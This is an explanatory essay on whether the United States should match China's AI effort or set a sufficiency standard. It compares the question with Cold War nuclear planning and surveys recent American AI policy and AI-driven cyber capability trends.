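# Should the United States match China in AI, or is a sufficient level enough?

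## The question and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2017, American officials, commissions and analysts have argued over how far Chinese progress should determine American effort. One answer is matching, in which a country sets its AI effort by what its rival spends or can do, so that neither pulls ahead. The other is sufficiency, in which a country sets its effort by what a defined task requires, even if its rival has more.

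The two rules may well recommend the same budget in any single year, but they can recommend different budgets once China changes course. If China doubled its spending on AI, an American government following a matching rule would have a reason to spend more immediately. Under a sufficiency rule, the government would first ask whether the Chinese increase had made any of its own tasks harder, such as defending power grids against cyberattack, and it might decide that it had not.

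Sufficiency is best known from nuclear strategy, where a country that is sure it can retaliate after an attack gains little from more warheads. But the distinction between sufficiency and matching applies to any kind of armament. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) distinguished states that arm in response to a rival from states that arm to meet an absolute need, "regardless of the actions of other states". His example of the second kind was the United States, which expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s without apparent reference to any other power. Huntington also distrusted absolute goals. He thought a state that announces one is more likely to be hiding from its rivals that it wants superiority, or from itself that it needs to take part in balancing power. A government could likewise call its AI programme sufficient while in practice matching China, by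 raising the target every time China advances.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Older models lose the label as better ones appear, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep spending. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they supply. Of the inputs to AI, compute looks most like a stockpile, since analysts can at least try to count chips. It is still only an input, and James Lewis argues in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that a competitor can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together or through software workarounds.

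Parity means having about as much capability as a rival, and superiority means having clearly more. Both require a way to measure capability. Lewis points out that in earlier arms races, observers could count battleships, missiles or bombs. For AI they have to choose among research spending, manufacturing capacity, business adoption and military systems in service, and he thinks carefully chosen statistics can support any story. American officials faced this problem as early as November 2019, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress, presented its interim report. The commission's chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said that the best and most original papers still came from the West. According to FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*, the commission's position was that China led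 in parts of the field but not in the whole.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, places it at the far end of a continuum that starts with narrow AI, meaning systems for a single task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as able as a human across the board, falls somewhere between the two. Horowitz confined his analysis to narrow AI, partly because experts disagreed about whether AI that outpaces humans was fairly close or hundreds of years away. Much of the later debate concerns the more advanced AI he set aside, where the stakes are much higher. Falling behind in software that sorts drone video is a minor disadvantage, but on some accounts a country that came second in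 superintelligence might never catch up.

An arms race is two or more rivals building up military power unusually fast, each in response to the other. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, judges speed by a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25. American defence spending on AI research and development was about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Doubling it would have raised the whole budget by less than 1 percent, so on Wallace's test there was no AI arms race at the time. Scharre left out private investment, which he acknowledged was the bulk of the money, because he argued that most of it did not go into weapons. That exclusion looks reasonable for narrow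 AI but is harder to defend if a commercial frontier model is itself a military asset.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. A security dilemma can exist without any unusual spending. Suppose the United States automates part of its air defences so that they react faster. Chinese commanders now face a quicker opponent and automate more of their own forces to keep up. Neither side gains an advantage, and people on both sides have less control over the fighting. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may even deter it from attacking, and that the harm comes from how the rival responds.

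Two states that each aim to match the other exactly can, in principle, stop advancing once they are equal, whatever level they have reached. But if each wants a small margin for safety, or slightly overestimates what the other has, both have to keep advancing indefinitely.

### Three things that "matching" can mean

Matching China in AI could mean equal spending, equal capability, or equal military use. Equal spending means that the United States and China put similar amounts of money or compute into AI. Equal capability means that each country's best systems can do about the same things. Equal military use means that both countries' armed forces use AI to a similar extent and get similar value from it. The same spending can produce more capability in one country than in another, and capable AI does not help an army whose officers keep working as before.

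A country can match its rivals in having a technology and still fall behind in using it, as Britain did with the aircraft carrier. Horowitz recounts that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was also the best in the world at using battleships, and it first imagined the carrier's aircraft as spotters for them. The Japanese and American navies treated the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz worries that the United States could fall behind in the same way with AI. He cites decades of research in which the effect of a new technology depended more on how organisations adopted it than on the technology itself. His evidence comes from technologies such as ships, rifles and machine guns, and it is less clear whether the finding would hold for an AI system that could do much of the reorganising itself.

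Scharre thinks that AI outside the military may bring the more consequential advantages in the long run, because productivity gains compound. He compares AI to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late, and the early industrialisers turned their wealth into military power. If AI follows that pattern, a country could have as much AI in its armed forces as its rival and still fall behind.

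### How the debate arose

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan for AI that called the technology "the new focus of international competition". On 1 September, in a televised lesson to open the school year, the Russian president Vladimir Putin told pupils that whichever country came to lead in AI would be "the ruler of the world" (Meyer 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). According to Gant News, he added that it would be better if nobody had a monopoly, and that Russia, if it led, would share its AI as it shared its nuclear technology.

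That autumn, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and the data firm Govini warned in a report that the US military had to choose whether to "lead the coming revolution, or fall victim to it". Work described the Chinese plan to CNN (2017) as a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite launch that alarmed Americans into spending heavily on science. He wanted the White House to lead a national response and did not think the country could rely on commercial research alone. He also suggested that the government pay for the education of promising AI students in return for their serving in a reserve corps while working for any company they liked. When reporters from Breaking Defense (2017) asked whether the country would undertake such an effort without a shock to frighten voters, Work answered, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind."

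In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that did not name China. The Pentagon was more direct the next day, as Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted, when it released the public summary of its AI strategy. The Department of Defense wrote that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". Arms Control Today took the strategy to rest on a belief that rivals were speeding ahead and that the United States had to redouble its efforts. That fairly explains the urgency, but most of the projects in the summary, such as analysing imagery, warning crews of hidden dangers and predicting when a part will fail, would be worth doing even if China had no AI. So in 2019 the Pentagon was already using its rivals' progress to justify the pace of its AI work and the usefulness of the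 tasks to justify its choice of projects.

In its interim report that November, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence similarly called on the government to fund more AI research and train an AI workforce (Fortune, 2019). The commissioners contrasted China's investment of billions with American federal research funding, which they said was at "pre-Sputnik levels", according to Nextgov's *Government Needs Investment, Cooperation on AI* (2019).

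Objections to the language of racing came almost at once. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what the United States was supposed to be racing towards, since machine learning has uses from recognising objects in images to composing symphonies, and nobody had defined "winning". They wanted talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command and control, among other things. But they still called American leadership in AI imperative and superiority necessary, though not enough by itself, so they were not arguing for sufficiency.

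In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, proposed a more definite goal. Its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition is much more demanding than the first and comes close to superintelligence, so it is unclear which of the two the programme was meant to reach.

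The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund them accordingly. They also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which confers national priority under the rules for allocating defence goods. All twelve members voted to approve the report. Martina and Tong (2024) observed in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commissioners did not say how much to spend or on what. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that they had more or less left the method to the executive branch. He argued for the programme on the grounds that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. This argument includes no figure for how much AI would be enough.

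The second Trump administration made the race official policy on 23 July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing AI as a race for "global dominance". It expects the country with the biggest AI ecosystem to write the world's standards and gain the most, both economically and militarily. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described the plan's focus as American supremacy in the race with China. By then Russia, which was prominent in the warnings of 2017 to 2019, had become a minor part of the discussion.

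The Action Plan separates the senses of matching more clearly than the slogans about it do. Its stated aim on capability is superiority: America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The White House treats use as a separate goal, and thinks the bottleneck is often slow adoption by large organisations rather than a shortage of models or tools. It also asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how far American, competitor and adversary security establishments have adopted AI, and to adjust their own programmes accordingly. This is close to matching in the strict sense, because American programmes would be adjusted directly in response to what rivals do.

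Politicians have also used the race as an argument against regulation at home. A Lawfare article that disputes the framing quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the People's Republic of China). It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it).

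### The four positions

Most participants in the debate hold some version of one of these views:

- The United States should keep its AI capability at least level with China's, and ahead of it where possible.
- The United States should decide what it needs AI to do for its security, build enough to do that reliably, and accept that China may have more.
- The United States and China should both hold back from the most dangerous AI development, above all the pursuit of superintelligence, on terms that each can check.
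- The United States should slow the development of frontier models to make them safer, but only as far as it can without losing its lead over China.

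## How nuclear planners decided how much was enough

In the 1960s, officials in the US Department of Defense tried to work out how many nuclear weapons the country needed by starting from what retaliation would require, rather than from how many weapons the Soviet Union had. A country has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. An enemy that expects ruinous retaliation has little reason to attack, however many weapons it owns. Missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground add nothing to this capability, and in a crisis they might tempt the enemy to strike first. So the United States put missiles in submarines, buried others in hardened silos and kept some of its bombers ready to take off at short notice.

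Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, also thought very large bombs were inferior for retaliation because they were much harder and costlier to protect, according to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*. Damage also grows more slowly than explosive power. Two well-placed 10-megaton warheads could do almost as much damage as one of 100 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). Planners therefore counted in "equivalent megatons", which adjust for this effect. One equivalent megaton is roughly one warhead of one megaton.

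### Assured destruction

McNamara called his standard assured destruction. In a January 1968 statement to Congress, he defined it as the ability to inflict "an unacceptable degree of damage" on any attacker at all times, even after a surprise attack (quoted in Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, 1972). He judged that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population would be enough. His planners added the ability to destroy half of Soviet industry to the standard.

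These percentages were a political judgment. Two of the planners, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, wrote that McNamara made it and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted it (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). McNamara had first set a higher goal, 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and then lowered it (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). That reduction runs against Huntington's suspicion that states with absolute goals really wanted superiority.

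Enthoven and Smith published the supporting calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They assumed a Soviet population of 247 million and estimated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached their targets:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
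| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads would kill about 370,000 people each, the next 100 about 150,000 each, and the last 400 in the table fewer than 20,000 each. Industrial damage levels off much sooner, rising by 13 percentage points between 100 and 200 warheads, 4 points between 200 and 400, and 1 point between 400 and 1,600.

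Additional warheads do less damage because a country has a limited number of large cities. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, describes such targets as immobile and more or less constant in number. A planner targets the largest cities first, so later warheads go to smaller towns or places already wrecked.

About 200 delivered warheads met McNamara's standard, and 400 exceeded it comfortably. Choosing this stopping point took political judgment, because deaths in the table keep rising through the last row, but the table did make a larger force look hardly worthwhile. Doubling the delivered force from 400 to 800 would add 9 percentage points to the share of the population killed and 1 point to the share of industry destroyed, and it is hard to imagine a Soviet leader who would accept losing 74 million people but not 96 million.

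That last step is a guess about psychology, and critics have attacked it ever since. The strategist Keith Payne, in a paper published by Brookings (2012), called the method "comforting and convenient" because it seems to say how much is enough with mathematical precision. His objection has some merit. Engineers could estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but nobody could measure how many deaths would deter a particular leader in a particular crisis. Even the physical estimates varied. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, McNamara said 400 weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of the country's industry, which is more deaths and less industrial damage than the table shows.

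### From warheads delivered to warheads bought

The table shows how many warheads reach their targets, and a country has to own more than that. Suppose half of a force survives a surprise attack, and four-fifths of the surviving warheads reach their targets. Delivering 400 then takes a force of 1,000. Arleigh Burke, the navy's chief in the late 1950s, made the same kind of allowance. According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, he believed that 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union, and fewer than 15 Polaris submarines could have held that many, but planners wanted a larger fleet so that enough would survive.

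The missiles the United States needed still depended partly on Soviet forces. If Soviet missiles became accurate enough to destroy more American silos, the United States would need more missiles, or better-protected ones, to deliver the same 400 warheads. It would not need to respond to a Soviet increase that didn't change the share of American warheads able to survive and reach their targets.

McNamara's staff aimed for 400 equivalent megatons on each "leg" of the American force (bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles), or 1,200 in all. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, said in 1996 that the target "was a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily," as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. In an interview that the National Security Archive published, he described the figure as a ceiling beyond which the Pentagon would not buy.

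McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made a similar point about McNamara's decision to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, Bundy says that McNamara chose a number that Congress would find large enough, and could not himself have shown that it was strategically necessary. The Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000. Bargaining seems to have set the size of the force at least as much as the table did. But the table gave McNamara an argument for stopping, and he would have had much more trouble keeping the force at 1,000 without one.

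### Nixon's sufficiency and Schlesinger's equivalence

According to *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966*, McNamara's strategy assumed that the Soviet Union would not try for parity, since it already had enough weapons to destroy the United States in retaliation. The Soviet Union then began a large build-up. In a late-1960s memorandum published by the National Security Archive, American officials expected it to pass the United States in total intercontinental megatonnage in 1968 or 1969. Even without that lead, they thought the American deterrent would be safe for the next five years or so, though they noted that some qualified military experts disagreed.

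Richard Nixon took up the word itself. At his first press conference as president, on 27 January 1969, he said he preferred "sufficiency" to either "superiority" or "parity". His administration had to decide what it meant. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended four criteria from a staff paper, as the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (1969) relate, and Nixon adopted them that June. National Security Decision Memorandum 16, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), required the United States to:

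- keep high confidence that its second-strike capability could deter an all-out surprise attack;
- make sure that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to strike first in a crisis;
- deny the Soviet Union the ability to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would itself suffer;
- deploy defences that would keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

Only the requirement to deter a surprise attack closely resembles assured destruction. The rule about relative damage compares the United States with its rival. If the Soviet Union had doubled the number of warheads it could land on American cities, American retaliation would have been as terrible as before, but the United States might have failed the test. Nixon's officials had included a form of matching in a policy they called sufficiency. They do not seem to have considered the list settled, since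 the National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Capabilities* order called for a study of possible changes to it, due by 1 October 1969.

James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973, set a standard he called "essential equivalence". American forces had to be roughly equal to Soviet forces overall, though not weapon by weapon, and the Soviet Union and America's allies had to see them as equal. In his report for the 1975 fiscal year, extracted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schlesinger warned that if the Soviet Union insisted on new strategic capabilities, "we will be forced to match them". He preferred that both sides reach equivalence at the lowest and least destabilising level. He also doubted that theories of deterrence had kept up with the threat, since they dated from an era of less accurate missiles and more vulnerable forces.

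Under essential equivalence, American and Soviet forces must look equal to foreign observers, so a Soviet weapon can create a need for an American one even if it has no effect on American retaliation. The standard has no fixed stopping point because it depends on what the Soviet Union builds.

### The gaps and the surplus

American estimates of Soviet forces were badly wrong at least twice. In the mid-1950s, intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred long-range bombers. It built far fewer, but Congress voted extra money for American bombers before photographs from U-2 spy planes showed that the forecast was wrong. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the bomber gap.

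In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and able to use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. In 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, against about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. The Army and Navy had disagreed with the alarming estimates, but officials sidelined them. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that his first task in office was to measure the gap. Within three or four weeks, he and his deputy found that the United States was ahead.

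A sufficiency standard only partly protects against overestimating an adversary's forces. If planners credit the Soviet Union with four hundred missiles it does not have, a matching rule requires the United States to build four hundred more. Under assured destruction, the extra missiles matter only if planners believe they could destroy American weapons before launch. But planners still have to estimate the number of Soviet missiles to work out how much of the American force would survive an attack.

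McNamara ended up with far more weapons than his standard required. In his 1967 speech he said that the forces on alert alone had more than 2,200, averaging over a megaton each, when 400 delivered would be enough. He explained elsewhere, in a passage that Boylan and colleagues quote, that American superiority was greater than he had planned and "more than we require". The United States had built the extra weapons as insurance against a huge Soviet build-up, and would have needed fewer if it had known more about Soviet plans. Pentagon policy encouraged this. According to the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, planners had to measure the force by assuming that a war began under the worst conditions they could reasonably imagine.

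The surplus kept growing even after the United States stopped adding launchers. Plans published by the National Security Archive held the force at 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines. But each new missile could carry several warheads and send them to separate targets (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRV). The planners expected the number of warheads on the missile force to rise from 1,400 in 1966 to over 4,000 by 1972. Including bombers, the deployed strategic force had about 10,000 warheads, according to a paper from the late 1970s in the archive of the Nautilus Institute (2012). That is 25 times the 400 in McNamara's calculation, although many of the later warheads were much smaller than a megaton.

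Insurance can't explain all of this, because the military also wanted nuclear weapons for other uses, including strikes on Soviet missile silos and on Soviet armies in Europe. Silos are very different targets from cities because the rival can build more of them. The Nautilus paper describes an American plan to move 300 new missiles at random among 9,000 silos, so that a Soviet attacker would have to hit all 9,000. A country that wants to destroy its rival's forces needs more weapons as the rival builds more, so having enough becomes close to matching. Scholars still disagree about how much each superpower was reacting to the other.

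### China's small force, and its growth

China came closer than either superpower to following a policy of sufficiency. Mao Zedong wanted only a small nuclear force, and China kept it small for decades. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and as late as 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s, when the United States and Russia each had thousands of warheads.

American analysts often expected China to build more warheads than it did. In 1984, the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have over 800 warheads by 1994, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). In 1999, the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice the number the Pentagon later reported.

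China's force has grown quickly since then. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that it has about 620 warheads, with more in production, and think it is the fastest-growing arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states. China has built three large new missile silo fields and is building more submarines. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it also reported slower production through 2024. China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium might be enough for that many warheads, but it would have to produce more to go far beyond that number. The Pentagon had earlier projected about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but its last three annual reports don't include that projection.

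Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues instead that the Pentagon's estimates have been too low. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier American estimate. The two accounts are compatible because the forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s were too high, while more recent ones were too low.

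Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China's nuclear expansion will lead to parity, and even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the current American stockpile. The gap looks larger when the count includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. With those included, Breaking Defense (2025) gave totals of 5,177 for the United States and 5,459 for Russia.

Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks China built up its arsenal largely because its leaders believed that apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his argument and adds a broader aim, which was to undermine American confidence in its own dominance. The Chinese government denies that it is competing, and says in a statement quoted in The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* that it will never join an arms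 race in spending, quantity or scale. A simpler possible explanation is that Chinese planners came to doubt whether 200 warheads would survive an American attack and get past American missile defences. In that case, they would still have been calculating how much was enough, but with new assumptions. Zhao's explanation is more troubling for the idea of sufficiency, because it means that China's leaders thought the comparison with the United States mattered in itself.

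### Does superiority buy anything?

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the best-known argument that a larger nuclear arsenal gives no advantage once each side can destroy the other after absorbing an attack. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and other work, he argued that the side with more weapons cannot use the extra ones to protect its cities, which remain as exposed as its rival's. The outcome of a crisis then depends on which side cares more about the issue and will run more risk over it, and extra warheads do not change either.

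In 1964, as Boylan and colleagues point out, McGeorge Bundy wrote that American presidents had aimed at nuclear superiority and that its value for peace "has never been small". But by 1969 he thought the arms race was a stalemate that even a very one-sided build-up would not break, because any real political leader would consider ten bombs on ten cities "a disaster beyond history".

Paul Nitze, who helped shape American nuclear policy from the Truman to the Reagan administrations, thought it dangerously complacent to plan only for deterrence. In 1960 he warned that a nation that also studied how to win a nuclear war might gain a decisive advantage over one that didn't. Harold Brown, later President Carter's secretary of defense, suggested in 1969 how that could happen. Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses to settle a major European crisis if they believed the United States would cease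 to exist and their own country would recover and dominate Europe.

Boylan and colleagues add that a Soviet leader would not have to believe this. With a large enough advantage in numbers, a prudent leader could pretend to find war tolerable and press for concessions. They also cite evidence that Soviet leaders cared about the balance. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet official Anastas Mikoyan told allied ambassadors that the missiles had gone to Cuba partly to change the power relation between the socialist and capitalist worlds. The ambassadors' account is second-hand, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that Soviet leaders did not care about numbers.

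In the 1970s Nitze and others in the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group, applied the argument to the new Soviet missiles, as did "Team B", a panel of outside experts that reviewed American intelligence in 1976. They held that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike and to fight and win a nuclear war. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008) recounts their case and concludes from Soviet records that the period of danger they feared never came. This weakens Nitze's reading of Soviet plans but doesn't settle whether a real advantage would have helped.

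In "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve" (2013), Matthew Kroenig tested whether states with more nuclear weapons do better in crises. He argued that a nuclear war would be a disaster for both sides, but that the side with more weapons would suffer somewhat less and could therefore run somewhat greater risks. He examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, which gave 26 pairs of opponents. The state with more warheads achieved its main aims in 14 of the pairs (54 percent), and the state with fewer did so in 4 (15 percent). The relationship remained when he controlled for other factors, such as conventional military strength.

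The 26 pairs come from only 20 crises, so a few disputed judgments about who won could change the result. Cuba counts as an American victory, although Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and in a sample this small, statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of such advantages from that of nuclear superiority. In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to give something up, and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others. But many of those threats involved only one nuclear power or none, so the study does not directly test Kroenig's claim about rivals that both have nuclear weapons.

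Jervis has the stronger argument on deterring an all-out attack, since a modest force that is sure to survive seems to provide nearly all the deterrence. The evidence on crisis bargaining is thin, and Kroenig could be right that having more weapons helps a little. Leaders may also act on the belief that it helps, as China's perhaps did, and a rival then has to deal with the results whether or not the belief is true.

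### The conditions that made sufficiency workable

Four features of nuclear weapons allowed McNamara to defend a fixed standard. Anyone who applies the idea to AI has to show that AI has similar features.

After a few hundred delivered warheads, more of them added little to the threat against Soviet cities. This limit applied only to threatening cities, and there was no comparable limit for missile silos, as the plan for 9,000 of them illustrates.

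Leitenberg judges that both superpowers long ago acquired enough weapons to retaliate after any plausible losses. Submarines did much to make this possible because an attacker could not find them all at once. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would have reopened the question of how many weapons were enough.

**Defences are weak.** Enthoven and Smith's office found that a nuclear war would kill very large numbers of Americans and Soviets whether the United States defended 52 cities against missiles, 25 or none. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who spent most of a year studying the problem, similarly concluded that offensive systems dominated the balance, as he recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense*. McNamara rejected a programme to limit damage under all circumstances. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he wrote that it would be very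 expensive and that its objective was "probably infeasible". If defences had worked well, 400 warheads might have become too few as soon as the Soviet Union built a defence against them. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which helped keep those defences weak.

**The rival's forces can be counted.** A planner needs to know roughly what could attack the force and what could stop it. By the mid-1960s satellites had made this much easier. McNamara's memorandum put the number of Soviet missiles in hardened silos at 168 to 218 for 1966, a range narrow enough to plan with. His forecast for 1971 was much wider, at 630 to 900. Treaties later let inspectors look more closely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty used neutron readings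 to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside.

Counting nuclear warheads has become harder again. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, and China has never published the size of its arsenal. Satellites can photograph China's new silos but can't show whether there are missiles inside. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to those silos.

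## The case for matching China or staying ahead

McNamara could disregard many extra Soviet missiles because they did not reduce the damage the United States could do in return. People who want the United States to match China in AI or stay ahead think AI offers no comparable protection. They say a country with weaker AI risks cyberattack, a faster opponent in war, slower economic growth than a rival, and foreign control over the AI that it and its allies use.

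The Trump administration largely agrees. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June memorandum about AI in national security sets the goal of "technological overmatch against every adversary". In mid-September President Trump announced a new agency, AI Force. Lee's *Dark models* (2026) describes it as Trump's response to industry leaders who wanted AI development to slow down.

### Equalling, outpacing and denying

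People who talk about competing with China in AI may have any of three policies in mind:

- Equalling China means keeping American AI about as capable as Chinese AI. The United States could slow down whenever China did.
- Outpacing China means keeping a margin over it. The United States would have to go on advancing for as long as China did, and its supporters rarely say how large the margin should be.
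- Denying China inputs means making it harder for Chinese developers to get what they need, above all advanced chips. The main tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad.

American policy is to outpace China in AI and to deny it the technology. In January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that uses "parity" to mean parity with the AI industry, not with China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release.

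Outpacing China and denying it chips both widen the gap, but they affect American security differently. Better American models don't make Chinese hackers less dangerous unless Americans use those models to strengthen their defences. Cutting off China's access to chips makes its hackers less dangerous even if American AI doesn't improve. However, denial doesn't make the American economy more productive, and it gives China a reason to do without American suppliers. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, notes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry.

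A country can also try to stay ahead without denying its rival everything. *To Stay Ahead of China in AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended keeping ties with China wherever the United States gained more from them and cutting the harmful ones. It listed computing hardware, where American controls have since concentrated, among the ties worth keeping.

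### What a country loses by falling behind

Of the four dangers, cyberattack has the most direct evidence. Software has flaws its makers don't know about, and whoever finds one first can fix it or use it to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withheld a model called Mythos Preview from general release. It could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that seemed highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic gave selected partners access, which helped the developers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American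 infrastructure.

In cybersecurity, the country with weaker AI has less time to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the better one, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. During that gap, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws that weaker models cannot yet find. If China had the better models, Chinese hackers would have that time to look for flaws, while American defenders searched with weaker tools.

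A few months can matter a great deal when capabilities grow this fast. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a person. The length of task that the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed by about 5.7 months. The lag is how many months the follower is behind, and the capability gap is how much less able its systems are at a given time. With a lag of 5.7 months, the follower can handle tasks half as long as the leader can. At the same rate of growth, a leader ahead by L months can handle tasks 2^(L/5.7) times as long, which is about 4 times for a lag of 12 months and 18 times for 24.

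The ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into more damage. The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no active defenders, and *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, cyberattacks had not risen in proportion to the record number of reported flaws. The article also reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of an upgrade in hacking that posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, though he did not say that anyone had used them against China. China, which is currently behind, is therefore making the same argument as the Americans who fear falling behind, as one would expect in a security dilemma.

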